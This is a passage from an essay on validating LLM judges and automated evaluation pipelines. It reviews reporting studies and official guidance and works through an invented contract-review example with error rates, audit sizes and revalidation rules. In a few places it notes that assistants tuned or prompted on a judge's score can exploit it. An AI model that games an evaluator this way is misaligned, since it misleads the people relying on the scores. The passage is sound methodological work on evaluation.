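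The form designed by Bordes and colleagues has 27 questions about an evaluation. One is about what kind of judge scores the outputs, with separate options for experts, ordinary people, reference-based metrics, code execution, specialised models and general language models. Others cover reliability, validity and robustness, and whether the evaluation is for development, choosing between models, deployment or research. The question about purpose comes close to a list of permitted uses. Bordes and colleagues completed the form for three well-known benchmarks as evidence that it works. This shows that its designers can fill it in, but not that others have adopted it.

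For *Measuring what Matters* (Bean, Kearns et al., 2025), 29 experts reviewed 445 benchmark papers from leading conferences between 2018 and 2024. Only 53.4% of the papers presented evidence that the benchmark measured what it was supposed to, and 16.0% used uncertainty estimates or statistical tests to compare results. Language-model judges appeared in 17.1%, a share that has probably grown since. The percentages are approximate because reviewers who read the same paper agreed only moderately (an average chance-corrected agreement of 0.52).

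The review ends with a checklist. The item that applies most directly to the evaluator is to check any automated parsing of answers for accuracy, consistency and bias. The checklist also includes uncertainty estimates, a description of the human raters, and an analysis of whether failures come from something other than the ability being tested. It doesn't include a judge's error rates on each system.

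The reviewers used an automated evaluator themselves and reported it better than many papers do, stating its task, sample, score, permitted use and likely failure in two or three sentences. They had GPT-4o mini screen 2,189 articles for relevance and checked it against human labels on 50 of them, where its F1 score was 84%. They used it only to exclude articles and acknowledged that it may have wrongly excluded some.

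Official guidance asks more of the judge. The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science's *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026) comes from a group of public bodies in nine countries and the European Union. It tells independent evaluators to:

- validate a judge's outputs against human judgements on a representative sample;
- check the judge for bias and calibration;
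- use the same scoring criteria and graders for every system;
- keep logs of the judge's work as well as the tested model's, with the versions and scoring settings;
- add periodic human review.

It also warns that deciding to automate can push evaluators towards whatever a machine can easily score. But it sets no minimum level of agreement, and it leaves the interpretation of results out of scope. An evaluator could follow all this advice and still publish a score without saying where the score is valid.

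Several items in the network's document repeat Bean and colleagues' checklist almost word for word, so the checklist has at least influenced official guidance.

In the United States, the guidance is still provisional. In January 2026, NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations* announced a draft of voluntary practices for choosing benchmarks, running evaluations, and analysing and reporting results. In early December, NIST's news list still showed no final version. In August, NIST's *The TEVV-Athlon Framework for Evaluating AI Systems* (2026) announced another draft, which sets out a four-stage method for building an assessment around an organisation's own objectives. Neither announcement offers evidence that organisations already follow these practices.

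*Evaluation Cards* (Reuel, Chim and colleagues, 2026) presents the largest survey of actual reporting, using a system that automatically collects published results and flags what is missing. For 96.5% of combinations of model, benchmark and metric, the record lacked at least one basic setting needed to repeat the evaluation. The median benchmark had 10.7% of the documentation that the paper's scheme calls for. Where model developers and outsiders had both reported on the same model and benchmark, developers supplied none of the basic settings, and outsiders supplied 17% of them on average.

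These figures probably make the documentation look worse than it is. The scheme has 28 fields, so 10.7% is three fields. Much of the information comes from automatically generated benchmark descriptions, but only 211 of the 635 benchmarks had one, so the median benchmark had none, whatever its own paper contained. The basic settings are mostly those of the tested model, such as its temperature, so the 96.5% doesn't measure how often authors leave out the judge's version or prompt. The scheme has a place for the judge's configuration, but the headline figures don't include how often anyone fills it in.

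### A worked statement

In this invented example, a company uses AI assistants to check contract clauses against its purchasing policies. For each clause, an assistant produces a finding, which consists of a verdict, a quotation and a reason. A hybrid pipeline then passes or fails the finding. Fixed rules check that the quotation appears in the contract, and a judge assesses the verdict and the reason.

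| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| Quality measured | Whether a company lawyer would accept the finding on one clause. Leaves out clauses that the assistant overlooked and any new wording it proposes |
| Tasks and language | Supply and service agreements in English; 12 purchasing policies; clauses of 30 to 400 words |
| Systems and styles | Assistants built on model families A, B and C; prose and bulleted lists. Tuning used only A and B |
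| Labels | Two commercial lawyers per finding, working separately and without the pipeline's verdict; a third settled disagreements. The first two agreed on 91% of findings |
| Test set | September 2026: 600 findings from 600 contracts, drawn at random, 200 per model family. None played a part in tuning |
| Versions | Pipeline 2.3, judge snapshot of 14 August 2026, prompt 7, parser 1.4 |
| Permitted uses | Ranking assistants built on A or B if their pass rates differ by at least 10 points. Reporting pass rates for A or B after correction with at least 200 fresh labels |
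| Uses not permitted | Approving a release without a lawyer's review. Training or prompt optimisation. Scoring assistants built on C or any untested family |
| Known failures | Rejects correct quotations shortened with an ellipsis (19 of 51 wrong rejections). Accepts wrong reasons that use the policy's vocabulary (14 of 26 wrong acceptances). Gave no verdict on 9 further findings, which the error rates exclude |
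| Test again when | A model family, judge, prompt, parser, contract type, language or labelling instruction changes; an assistant has been tuned on the score; or 71 or fewer verdicts match in a quarterly audit of 91. Expires on 30 September 2027 |

The statement also needs its error rates, with 95% intervals.

| Model family | Good findings passed | Bad findings failed |
|---|---|---|
| A | 138 of 150: 92% (87% to 95%) | 45 of 50: 90% (79% to 96%) |
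| B | 135 of 150: 90% (84% to 94%) | 44 of 50: 88% (76% to 94%) |
| C, not used in tuning | 126 of 150: 84% (77% to 89%) | 35 of 50: 70% (56% to 81%) |

A team could describe the same pipeline more vaguely as "a validated evaluator for legal documents, with 87% agreement with expert lawyers". The figure is correct, since 523 of the 600 verdicts matched, but a reader with German leases and an assistant from a fourth model family would reasonably expect it to apply there too. The description also leaves out that the pipeline passes 30% of bad findings from family C.

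Comparing pass rates wouldn't have revealed the problem with C. Lawyers accepted 75% of the findings from each family, and the pipeline passed 70.5% of the findings from both B and C. It passed more bad findings from C than from B but also failed more good ones, and the extra errors cancelled out. If both assistants got harder contracts and only 40% of their findings were good, the pipeline would pass 43% of B's findings and 52% of C's at the same error rates. C would then look 8 or 9 points better than an equally good assistant. This is why the statement includes both error rates and rules out scoring C.

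The 10-point minimum for ranking comes from the intervals. If A and B were equally good, at 75%, the uncertainty in their error rates could still make them appear about 7 points apart. The other 3 points allow for random variation in which findings the pipeline scores.

### When to test again

Under the chemistry guideline, how much to revalidate after a change depends on which aspects of performance the change affects. Applying the same principle can save an AI team a good deal of labelling, because not every change requires a complete new test.

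| Event | What to do |
|---|---|
| New judge model, or a new provider for the same model | Rescore the stored findings and recalculate both error rates |
| Edited prompt, threshold or parser | Score labelled findings that nobody consulted while making the edit |
| New model family behind an assistant | Have lawyers label a random sample of its findings |
| New contract type or language | Label findings of that kind, using lawyers who know it |
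| New lawyers or labelling instructions | Have the new lawyers relabel part of the old set |
| Assistant trained or prompted to score well | Label findings from the optimised assistant |

Old labels are enough on their own only for a change of judge, as with Li's anchors.

Some changes go unnoticed, so a team also needs regular audits. People label a random sample of recent outputs, and the team compares their labels with the pipeline's verdicts. The labellers shouldn't know those verdicts, which might influence their labels. The sample has to include outputs the pipeline seemed sure about. User complaints and low-confidence cases can help the team find new kinds of failure, but they can't give an agreement rate.

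The size of the audit depends on the fall in agreement that the team wants to detect. If agreement should be p₀ and the team wants to notice a fall to p₁, the number of labels is approximately

n = [(z_α · √(p₀(1 − p₀)) + z_β · √(p₁(1 − p₁))) / (p₀ − p₁)]²

For a one-sided test with a 5% false-alarm rate, z_α is 1.645. For 80% power, meaning an 80% chance of detecting the fall if it has happened, z_β is 0.842. With p₀ = 0.85 and p₁ = 0.75, the top of the fraction is 0.587 + 0.364 = 0.952. Dividing by 0.10 and squaring gives about 91.

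| Agreement falls from 85% to | Labels needed |
|---|---|
| 80% | 342 |
| 75% | 91 |
| 70% | 43 |

The team raises an alarm if 71 or fewer of the 91 verdicts match. Because the cut-off must be a whole number, the actual power is about 78%, and the false-alarm rate is 4.8%. The calculation also treats 85% as a fixed standard. Comparing this year's agreement with last year's would take about 197 labels from each year, because both figures come from samples.

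Repeating an audit raises the chance of a false alarm. If agreement stays at exactly 85%, the chance of at least one false alarm is 18% over four quarterly audits and 45% over twelve monthly audits. A team that checks constantly needs a test designed for repeated checks, like the one in Li's monitor.

An audit of 91 findings can also miss a serious problem in a small group. If a fifth of all findings concern service agreements, the sample will contain about 18 such findings. A test on those 18 alone would detect a fall from 85% to 75% only 28% of the time.

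Overall agreement is especially poor at detecting the error that matters most in release decisions, which is passing bad findings. Suppose the pipeline starts passing 30% of bad findings from families A and B, up from 11%. Only a quarter of findings are bad, so overall agreement falls from 90.5% to about 86%, and the quarterly audit would raise an alarm about 3% of the time. A team that relies on the pipeline to stop bad findings should also label a random sample of the findings it passed. The share of bad findings in that sample would rise from about 4% to 10%, which is much easier to detect.

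### Cost, and statements that nobody reads

This process can take a lot of expert time. If a lawyer needs six minutes per finding, having two lawyers label 600 findings takes 120 hours, and each quarterly audit takes another 18. Few teams will spend that much time on an internal dashboard, and they don't need to. The chemistry guideline allows a shorter validation when a company applies an established method to a new purpose and can justify it, and the FDA's draft matches the effort to the risk.

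A team with less time can make a narrower claim. Testing only family A would take 40 hours, and the statement would then cover only family A. Even 50 labels are worth reporting. If 43 verdicts match, agreement is 86%, with an interval from 74% to 93%, which is enough to rule out a judge that is no better than guessing on a balanced set. Gathering the evidence costs money, but writing the statement then takes only an hour or so. Most of the vague statement's faults came from leaving out information the team already had.

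The audit is harder to scale back safely, because skipping it has no visible consequences until something goes wrong. A team without the resources for an audit can give its statement of where the metric is valid an early expiry date, so that an unchecked claim at least lapses.

A more serious objection is that people will ignore the statement. Reuel and colleagues say that documentation evaluators must fill in by hand has not been widely adopted, and their interviews suggest that readers are short of time too. All the policy specialists they interviewed said people in their field need clear takeaways because they can't piece together the technical details. In its *Comment on NIST AI 800-2* (2026), The Box Commons also asks NIST to recognise non-technical readers, since evaluation results increasingly inform certification, regulatory compliance and insurance. A ten-row table with confidence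 intervals won't help many of these readers.

Reuel and colleagues fill in as much of the record as possible automatically and offer two views of it. Researchers get the settings and the missing fields, while everyone else gets a summary of what the benchmark measures, its main caveat and its intended use. The people they interviewed generally liked it, and one said it saved a huge amount of time. But there were only 12 interviews, and people can like a summary without making better decisions because of it. The planned usability studies might show whether it improves decisions.

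Software can also apply the statement when nobody reads it. The contract pipeline already records the language, the contract type and the versions of its components. If an output comes from an untested model family, the dashboard can show "untested" instead of a pass rate, and the training code can reject the score as a reward. This works only for conditions a program can recognise. A supplier may not disclose which model its assistant uses, and no program can reliably detect that a prompt has been tuned on the score. People who need a number may also bypass these checks.

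For those cases, a short version should appear next to every score. For the contract pipeline, it could read, "This pipeline ranks assistants built on model families A and B on English supply and service contracts, if their scores differ by at least 10 points. It passes about one in ten bad findings. It should not be used for training or to approve a release."
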